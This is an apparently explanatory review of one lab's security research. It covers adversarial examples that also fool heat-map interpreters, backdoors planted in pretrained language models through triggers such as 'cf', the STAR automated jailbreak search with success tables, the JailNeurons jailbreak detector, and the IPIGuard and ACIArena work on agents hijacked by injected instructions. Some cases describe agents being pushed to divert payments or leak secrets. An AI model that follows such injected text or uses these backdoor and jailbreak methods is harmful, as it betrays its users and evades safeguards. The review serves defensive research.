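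Other researchers made this kind of mistake too. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues said they built *RobustBench*, a later benchmark, because evaluations are often faulty and overestimate robustness. RobustBench runs a fixed set of strong attacks on the defended model itself, and counts the model as failing on an image if any attack succeeds. Even so, Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, described another defence at the same conference whose accuracy fell to 0% after he changed one line of its test code.

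### Fooling the explanation as well

While DEEPSEC was under review, Ji was also working with Ting Wang's group on whether people could catch an attack by looking at explanations of a model's output. Many image classifiers come with an interpreter, a program that draws a heat map over the picture to show which parts influenced the label. If a classifier labels a photograph of a dog "truck" and the heat map highlights a patch of empty grass, a person can see that something is wrong.

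*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, by Xinyang Zhang and colleagues, first appeared as a preprint in December 2018 and then at USENIX Security in 2020. Zhang was a member of Wang's group. The paper describes an attack that makes the classifier give the wrong label while the heat map still looks normal. If f is the classifier, g the interpreter and x₀ the original picture, the attacker looks for a new picture x that makes this sum as small as possible:

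L_label(f(x), c) + λ · L_map(g(x; f), m), with no pixel of x more than ε away from x₀

The first term is small when the classifier gives the label c that the attacker wants. The second is small when the heat map resembles m, which can be the heat map of the original picture. The number λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. An ordinary attack uses only the first term and often changes the heat map without aiming to.

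Zhang and colleagues tried this on four kinds of interpreter. The first colours each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would affect the prediction. The second, class activation mapping, uses the last layers of the network to locate the features that support the prediction. The third searches for the smallest region whose removal would destroy the prediction, and the fourth trains a second network to draw the map directly.

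The attack differs slightly for each kind of map. The first kind is made of gradients, so the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient. In networks built from the usual on-or-off units, this is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the picture. The researchers therefore replaced the sharp switch with a smooth curve while they calculated the attack. For the third kind, the attacker has to alternate between updating the picture and updating the interpreter's search, because every change to the picture changes the region that the search would find.

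In tests on everyday photographs, the joint attack changed the label about as reliably as an ordinary attack, and the heat maps stayed close to those of the unaltered pictures. The attack was white-box, which makes the strong assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of both programs. Still, the result makes it much less reassuring to have a doctor check the heat map on a skin-cancer scan, one of the uses the researchers considered.

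The researchers argued that an interpreter captures only part of how the classifier reaches its answer, which leaves room to change the answer without changing the map. An attack made for one interpreter often failed to fool another, so a defender could compare maps from several interpreters. However, an adaptive attacker could add a term to the sum for each one. The researchers also proposed a form of adversarial training that uses these altered pictures to make the interpreter's map follow the classifier's decision more closely.

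### From altered inputs to altered models

Ji and Wang's group had also begun to study attacks in which the attacker supplies the model. In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, presented at CCS in 2018, Yujie Ji and colleagues examined the case of a developer who downloads a pre-trained model and builds a classifier on top of it. The downloaded part, called a feature extractor, turns each picture or recording into a list of numbers, which the classifier uses to produce an answer.

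The attacker picks one particular input in advance, such as a photograph of one patient's skin, and adjusts the feature extractor until it produces numbers for that photograph that are typical of a different diagnosis. To keep the rest of the model working, the attacker changes only parameters that matter a lot for the chosen photograph and little for others. The researchers tested this on skin-cancer screening, speech recognition, face verification and automatic steering. The altered models gave wrong outputs for the chosen inputs with high probability and worked normally on others, even after developers had tuned the complete system. The attack needs no trigger, but it works only on inputs chosen in advance, whereas a backdoor attacker can add the trigger to any input.

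In 2020, Ren Pang and colleagues, also led from Wang's group, studied attacks in which one attacker alters both the input and the model. Their CCS paper, *A Tale of Evil Twins*, describes a trade-off between the visible change to the input and the damage to the model's behaviour on everything else. They found that the two methods reinforce each other, since a slightly larger change to the input lets the attacker do far less damage to the model, and vice versa. A backdoor designed this way can therefore get past a defence that checks only the input or only the model.

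In 2022 Pang and colleagues, again including Ji, published *TrojanZoo*, an open platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences on image classifiers. Much like DEEPSEC, it collects many published attacks and defences in one code base, with separate measures for each. Unlike in DEEPSEC, the researchers also tested adaptive attacks, and found that these could often evade a defence used alone. They also found that a single-pixel trigger was often enough to activate a backdoor. The adaptive tests make *TrojanZoo* a better guide than DEEPSEC to how effective a defence is, although its results still come from image models.

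The partnership has continued, and NESA Lab lists papers with Wang up to 2026. Several are about the risks of training one model jointly across organisations that hold different facts about the same people.

### A backdoor that survives adaptation

The lab's students led its best-known backdoor paper, *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Lujia Shen and colleagues, CCS 2021), with Wang as last author. Most earlier backdoors in language models tied a trigger to a label, such as "positive", so the attacker had to know what the finished system would do. Somebody who uploads a general model for anyone to download can't know that, because one user may build a spam filter from it and another a detector of insults.

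Shen and colleagues instead tied the trigger to an internal representation. Models such as BERT, released by Google in 2018, turn a whole text into a vector of several hundred numbers. To build a classifier, users usually add a small final layer that maps this vector to a label. The attacker picks a fixed vector v and trains the model to produce it whenever the text contains a rare string such as "cf".

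To do this he keeps a clean copy of the model as a reference. If h(x) is the vector from the model under attack and h₀(x) the vector from the clean copy, training reduces the sum of two errors:

‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² for ordinary texts, and ‖h(x + trigger) − v‖² for texts with the trigger

The first error keeps the model useful, so its new owner sees nothing odd, and the second plants the backdoor. The attacker needs only ordinary unlabeled text and doesn't need to know what tasks the model will later be used for.

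Suppose a user adds a layer that gives each label k the score w_k · h + b_k and picks the label with the highest score. For any text with the trigger, h is close to v, so the scores are almost the same every time and the model picks the same label, whether the message is abusive or friendly. Fine-tuning (further training on the user's own examples) could in principle undo this, but those examples will hardly ever contain "cf", so they don't train the model to treat it differently.

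The attacker doesn't know in advance which label v will produce. If it is "spam", the trigger is useless to someone sending spam. The attacker therefore plants several triggers with different vectors and tries them on the finished system. In the simplest case, with two labels and no constants b_k, the label depends only on the sign of (w₁ − w₂) · h. The vectors v and −v must then give opposite labels, so two triggers cover both. With more labels, the attacker needs more vectors, and some labels may still be impossible to produce.

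Shen and colleagues tested the attack on several models, including BERT, XLNet and BART. The later tasks included text classification and named-entity recognition, which is marking the names of people, places and organisations. The researchers measured whether a trigger worked, how many copies of it a text needed, and how much of the text those copies took up. The last two measures are useful because a trigger that an attacker must repeat ten times in a short message is easy to spot. The backdoor carried over to both kinds of task. The researchers confirmed the threat together with Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

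The result weakens the common assumption that adapting a downloaded model to a new task will remove whatever its maker put in. But the attacker still has to persuade people to download the altered model and be able to send text to the finished system. A filter that removes rare, meaningless strings would also stop the crudest triggers.

### Looking for backdoors without knowing the trigger

Later backdoors avoid such filters by using a feature of the whole text as the trigger, such as its style or grammatical structure, rather than a single word. *CLIBE*, which Rui Zeng and colleagues presented at NDSS in 2025, is a detector for these "dynamic" backdoors in transformers, the type of network used in nearly all current language models.

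The detector takes a few sample texts and looks for a small change to the model's parameters that makes it give them all one chosen label. It then tests the changed model on other texts. In a clean model, the change mostly affects the original samples. A backdoored model already has a hidden mechanism for producing the attacker's label, so a small change can activate it on many other texts. The model is suspect if the change affects an unusually large number of other texts. The defender needs the model's parameters but doesn't have to guess the trigger.

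CLIBE performed well against three dynamic attacks on four classification tasks, and Zeng and colleagues also tested it against adaptive attacks. They then scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and found one that probably contained a dynamic backdoor, which they reported to the site. A statistical test can't show whether somebody planted it on purpose. The researchers also extended CLIBE to models that generate text. In 2026, the lab turned to backdoors in the weights of large language models.

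## Jailbreaks and attacks on AI agents, 2023 to 2026

NESA Lab turned to large language models in late 2023, starting with problems it had already studied. In September it announced a defence against backdoors in pre-trained language models. In November it announced a method for making large language models more robust. Lujia Shen, who had earlier planted backdoors in BERT, led that work.

AdversaFlow (2024), by Dazhen Deng and colleagues including Ji, is a visual tool for red-teaming language models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses before others do. It won an honourable mention at IEEE VIS, a visualisation conference. A person has to study its display, but the lab's later work automates more of the job. RiskAtlas, which Deng and Ji co-wrote for the ACL conference in 2026, generates harmful test prompts about specialised subjects.

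### STAR: searching for new kinds of jailbreak

In automated jailbreaking, one language model usually writes prompts, tries them on another and keeps those that work. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *STAR* that these attacking models soon keep returning to a few familiar tricks, such as role-playing, because those already succeed. A developer who tests a model this way may defend against those tricks and miss the rest.

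STAR therefore separates inventing a strategy from writing the prompt. To find new strategies, the researchers represent each of 100 known ones as a direction in the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen3-4B. They mix these directions at random and have the model describe the resulting strategy. Another copy of Qwen3-4B, trained by trial and error, then turns a strategy and a harmful question into a prompt. The researchers don't need access to the target model's internals.

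Liu and colleagues trained STAR against Llama-2-7B and then used it on other models. The table shows attack success rates on 100 harmful questions that STAR had not seen in training.

| Target | STAR | Best of four earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 77% | 45% (AutoDAN-Turbo) |
| Llama-2-13B | 77% | 40% (AutoDAN-Turbo) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 80% (GPTFuzz) |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 62% | 55% (GPTFuzz) |
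| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 86% | 82% (GPTFuzz) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 83% | 82% (GPTFuzz) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 89% | 86% (GPTFuzz) |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72% | 68% (GPTFuzz) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 68% | 57% (AutoDAN-Turbo) |

STAR has a large lead on the Llama 2 models and a small one on most others. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which answers counted as successes, including its own. It agreed with human labels on 92 of 100 sample answers, which is good, but leads of one to four points are weak evidence given the judge's errors and the small number of questions. STAR did better on a second benchmark, which scores the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1, reaching 0.96 on GPT-4-Turbo against 0.69 for the best earlier method.

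The percentages in the table also overstate each method's typical success rate, because they come from its five most effective strategies or prompts. When Liu and colleagues picked prompts at random, STAR's succeeded 23.1% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 33.6% on GPT-4-Turbo, still better than AutoDAN-Turbo's 13.8% and 27.0%.

The two sets of figures are consistent if a question counts as answered when any one of five prompts works. An attacker with a 23.1% chance of success on each of five independent tries would succeed at least once 73% of the time, and STAR scored 75% on Llama-2-7B with five randomly chosen strategies per question. So the headline rates probably measure how often an attacker succeeds within five tries.

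STAR's strategies were more varied than AutoDAN-Turbo's, with an average distance between their descriptions of 0.51 against 0.32. But variety had little effect on the success rate. With 20 starting strategies instead of 100, the average distance fell from 0.50 to 0.18, while success on Llama-2-7B fell only from 77% to 76%. Replacing the trained prompt writer with an untrained model that had seen a few examples cut the success rate to 41%, so most of the improvement comes from training the prompt writer. Varied strategies could still help a red team find more separate weaknesses, but the distance between two descriptions doesn't show whether the strategies exploit different ones.

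The paper also describes the random mixing as recombining a few basic "primitives", but the researchers kept 98 primitives for 100 strategies, so this step condensed almost nothing.

Most of the targets were old by the time the paper appeared at ICLR in 2026. Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo date from 2023, and the newest target, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025. The attack succeeded less often on Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 than on the older Gemini, and the results on those two models are the most useful guide to newer ones. The lab released STAR's code but withheld the full set of prompts.

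### JailNeurons: detecting a jailbreak from inside the model

Attackers have more ways to jailbreak a model that accepts pictures as well as text. For example, they can write a forbidden request inside the picture, or change its pixels slightly to push the model towards a harmful answer. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From "Sure" to "Sorry"*, built a detector that looks for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal activity before the model answers.

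The researchers first trained a simple classifier on the activity of a single layer. It was almost perfect on the kind of attack it was trained on, but whichever layer they used, its accuracy did not stay above 80% on every other kind of data. They suspected that most of the activity was unrelated to jailbreaks, so they looked for the few neurons whose activity was related.

Their method starts with a jailbreak that works. If o is a layer's list of neuron activities, the researchers give each neuron a number between 0 and 1 in a mask m, and replace o with (1 − m) ⊙ o, where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. A mask value of 0 leaves a neuron alone and a value of 1 silences it. They then adjust the mask to make this sum as small as possible:

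λ · (sum of all mask values) + (the model's error in producing "Sorry")

The first term penalises silencing more neurons than necessary, and the second rewards masks that turn the harmful answer into a refusal. Neurons with mask values above a threshold are the "JailNeurons". With λ at 0.1 or more, they made up less than 2% of all neurons in every model tested.

The finished detector reads the JailNeurons in every third or fifth layer, without silencing them, while the model processes the input. A linear classifier then uses their combined activity to label the input a jailbreak or an ordinary request. Gan and colleagues tested the detector on four open models with about seven billion parameters each: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. The table shows the share of successful jailbreaks each detector caught on LLaVA, with false alarms held to 5% or less.

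| Detector | JailBreakV (mixed attacks) | FigStep (text in pictures) | JAMLLM (altered pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailNeurons, trained on JailBreakV | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% |
| JailNeurons, trained on FigStep | 73.2% | 100% | 52.4% |
| JailDAM | 91.3% | 92.6% | 34.2% |
| GradSafe | 86.2% | 74.2% | 53.4% |
| CIDER | 42.6% | 1.0% | 76.6% |

The version trained on JailBreakV is clearly the best, but JailBreakV already contains attacks like FigStep, so only JAMLLM tests it on an unfamiliar kind of attack. This version caught 94.2% of the JAMLLM attacks on LLaVA and 85.3% on Janus-Pro. The version trained on FigStep alone did worse than several rivals on the other two collections, so a defender needs a varied set of known jailbreaks to train on.

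The choice of harmless examples mattered just as much. When Gan and colleagues used MM-Vet, a varied set of questions about pictures, the detector wrongly flagged none of the pictures with questions and 1.9% of ordinary text prompts. On two sets of tasks for agents that operate a screen, it wrongly flagged 1.2% and 2.2%. False alarms on other data rose to between 16.8% and 34.6% when they used multiple-choice questions instead, and to between 19.8% and 28.5% when they used text-only prompts. They suggest that these versions of the detector had learned superficial features, such as whether there was a picture.

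Even a 1.9% false alarm rate could be too high for a busy service. If one message in a thousand is a jailbreak, the detector would flag about 19 harmless messages for every attack. Most of its mistakes were on borderline questions, such as a request to list the key events of the Second World War. It also raised more false alarms on two test sets designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

Speed is less of a problem. The check took 1.02 seconds on LLaVA, while the model took 12.08 seconds to write an answer without the detector. Blocking an attack saves the time spent writing an answer, but ordinary users still have to wait for theirs.

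The explanation of why the detector works is less convincing than its detection rates. Silencing the JailNeurons of one layer during a successful attack raised the probability of "Sorry" from almost zero to about 0.20 on Janus-Pro and to between 0.26 and 0.46 on LLaVA, while silencing random neurons had almost no effect. But the researchers had selected the JailNeurons for this effect, so the test confirms that the selection worked but doesn't show that these neurons cause jailbreaks in general. Accuracy on ordinary text prompts also fell from 95.6% to 72.2% when the researchers used "unfortunately" instead of "sorry" to find the neurons.

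In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, a paper from Tongji University in Shanghai, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks put image-and-text models into a distinct internal state. This outside finding makes it plausible that a detector can recognise jailbreaks, but it doesn't confirm the lab's detection rates.

The main experiments used existing attacks, none of which were designed to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker with the model's parameters could search for a picture that produces a harmful answer while keeping the JailNeurons' activity normal. Ji and Ting Wang's group had used the same approach years earlier to fool a classifier and its heat map at the same time.

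### IPIGuard: planning before reading

The lab also began to attack commercial products built around language models. PRSA, by Yong Yang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025), steals the prompts behind commercial prompt services. The lab also studied AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a bank account to carry out tasks. Ping He and colleagues automated red-teaming for agents that connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Yuyou Gan led a survey of security and privacy threats to agents. NESA Lab lists both as 2026 journal papers.

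A major threat to agents is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page. Many defences try to detect these instructions or make the model ignore them. *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead has the agent decide what to do before it reads anything untrusted.

The agent first sees only the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and trusted background information. It uses these to draw up a graph of tool calls, with arrows showing which calls need results from others. Suppose a user asks for a calendar reminder about a hotel if its rating is above 4 and its price is below 200. The plan has three calls that look up the rating, price and address, and all three lead to a fourth that creates the reminder. The agent doesn't know the address yet, so it marks that field as unknown and fills it in later.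 If the hotel's reviews contain an instruction to book a different hotel, the plan has no booking call to carry it out.

A fixed plan is too rigid for many tasks. An agent looking for a message may learn only after it starts that it has to search four chat channels. IPIGuard therefore lets the agent add calls that only read information during the task, but not calls that change something, such as one that sends money.

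The plan also can't stop an attack that uses the same tool as the user's task. In one example, a user asks the agent to pay Spotify the difference after a 10% price rise, and the payment history contains an instruction to send as much money as possible to another account. The plan already includes a payment, so the attacker only has to change the recipient and amount. IPIGuard therefore has the agent write a separate call for any new instruction it finds. The system never carries out this call but reports that it succeeded. The agent then returns to the original payment and sends Spotify the correct $5.

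An and colleagues tested IPIGuard on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks and 629 attack cases. They used six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini, but made the full comparison only on GPT-4o-mini. The table's first two columns show averages across four published attacks, and the times are for the strongest attack.

| Defence | Attack success rate | User's task completed under attack | Time per task |
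|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 54.3% | 7.1 s |
| Detector that stops the task | 4.4% | 26.5% | 23.2 s |
| Tool Filter (choosing the allowed tools in advance) | 2.1% | 53.4% | 6.0 s |
| Spotlight (marking outside text) | 11.3% | 55.1% | 7.7 s |
| Sandwich (repeating the user's request) | 5.3% | 44.0% | 65.9 s |
| IPIGuard | 0.7% | 58.8% | 13.9 s |

Tool Filter, a simpler version of the same idea, comes closest to IPIGuard on security and takes less than half the time. The difference in security is larger under the strongest attack, which succeeded 4.9% of the time against Tool Filter and 0.6% against IPIGuard.

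IPIGuard had little effect on how many tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack. The undefended agent completed 68.0%, while the paper reports 67.0% for IPIGuard in its text and 69.1% in its tables. Allowing extra read-only calls was essential, because an agent with neither these calls nor the fake ones completed only 52.6%. IPIGuard also used more than twice as many tokens, the pieces of text by which providers usually charge.

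The agent does worse on one kind of request, which the average doesn't show. For example, an agent told to pay the bills on a to-do list can't plan the payments before reading the list. An and colleagues argue that people should avoid such requests because they expose the agent to injection. That is sound security advice, but many people want an assistant for this kind of task.

The treatment of read-only calls as harmless is also questionable, because a web address can carry private data, so visiting an attacker's website could leak something the agent has just read. The researchers consider some of the remaining "successful" attacks to have no real-world impact because they only made the agent visit a website of the attacker's choice. IPIGuard also doesn't cover injections that only change what the agent tells the user, such as a false summary.

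None of the four attacks was designed to beat IPIGuard. An adaptive attacker would probably target the unknown fields rather than the plan, for instance by putting a false account number in an invoice. Such an attack would contain no new instruction for the fake call to absorb. The ban on unplanned actions should hold whatever the model reads, but filling in the fields still depends on the model's judgement.

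### ACIArena: injections that spread between agents

IPIGuard protects a single agent, but some systems divide a job among several, such as a planner, a programmer and a reviewer. These agents tend to trust each other's messages. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when an attacker controls one of the agents.

The benchmark has 1,356 test cases built from 28 attacks. An attacker can get in through material an agent reads, the description of an agent's role, or messages between agents. The attacks aim to make the system do something else, spoil its work or extract secrets. The researchers ran them on six published multi-agent systems working on mathematics, programming, science and medical questions. They used exact text matching or a language model to judge whether each attack had succeeded.

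They also measured how far attacks spread. If agent a is L_a steps from the final answer, and attacks that start there succeed at rate ASR_a, the score is:

PVI = Σ (L_a / ΣL) · ASR_a

The score is an average that gives more weight to agents further from the end. Suppose three agents work in a line, and attacks succeed 30% of the time from the first, 60% from the second and 90% from the last. The ordinary average is 60%, but the score is (3 × 30 + 2 × 60 + 1 × 90) / 6 = 50%, because attacks from the earlier agents, which have more weight, often fail to reach the answer.

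Programming was the most vulnerable task. With GPT-4o-mini, attempts to redirect the system succeeded 100% of the time on programming tasks in MetaGPT and LLM Debate. On mathematics, the success rate was at most 28% in every system. An and colleagues suggest that programs have many lines where a harmful instruction can be hidden, and that a small change can alter what the whole program does.

Attacks on programming tasks succeeded least often against CAMEL, a system that includes a critic, at 20.3%. But CAMEL solved only 14.4% of the programming tasks without an attack, so it may simply have failed to carry out the attacker's instructions too. AgentVerse, which also has a critic, is better evidence that such a role helps. It solved 57.8% of the tasks, more than any other system, and the same attacks succeeded 48.1% of the time.

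The researchers then added defences, including their own, ACI-Sentinel. After each agent's turn, it removes everything except the information needed for the task. The table gives attack success rates on programming tasks for two of the systems, from runs with their own undefended baseline.

| System and defence | Redirecting | Spoiling | Extracting secrets | Tasks solved without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
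| MetaGPT, none | 79.4% | 79.6% | 60.4% | 57.8% |
| MetaGPT, Sandwich | 10.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 51.1% |
| MetaGPT, ACI-Sentinel | 0.0% | 7.1% | 9.8% | 44.4% |
| AgentVerse, none | 50.3% | 60.4% | 61.6% | 60.0% |
| AgentVerse, Sandwich | 32.5% | 60.4% | 58.0% | 66.7% |
| AgentVerse, ACI-Sentinel | 11.7% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 62.2% |

The Sandwich defense protected MetaGPT well against two kinds of attack but made the theft of secrets more likely, a difference that a test with only one kind of attack would have missed. An and colleagues explain that theft attacks hide the request for secrets inside the legitimate task, so when Sandwich repeats the task, it also reinforces the request.

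The paper says that ACI-Sentinel "outperforms all baselines", which is true against attacks that steal secrets but not against attacks that spoil the agents' work. Against the second kind, the Sandwich defence protected MetaGPT better, and AgentVerse did worse with ACI-Sentinel than with no defence. The researchers had also refined their attacks before adding any defences, so even the good results don't show how ACI-Sentinel would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. Carlini had made a similar objection to DEEPSEC seven years earlier.

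Although the paper appeared in April 2026, the researchers tested only 2024 models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B) because newer ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 cost too much to run. Newer models might resist attacks better, although the larger GPT-4o was more vulnerable on average than GPT-4o-mini. The researchers consider systems designed to be secure from the start, such as IPIGuard, more promising, but they did not test such a design with several agents.
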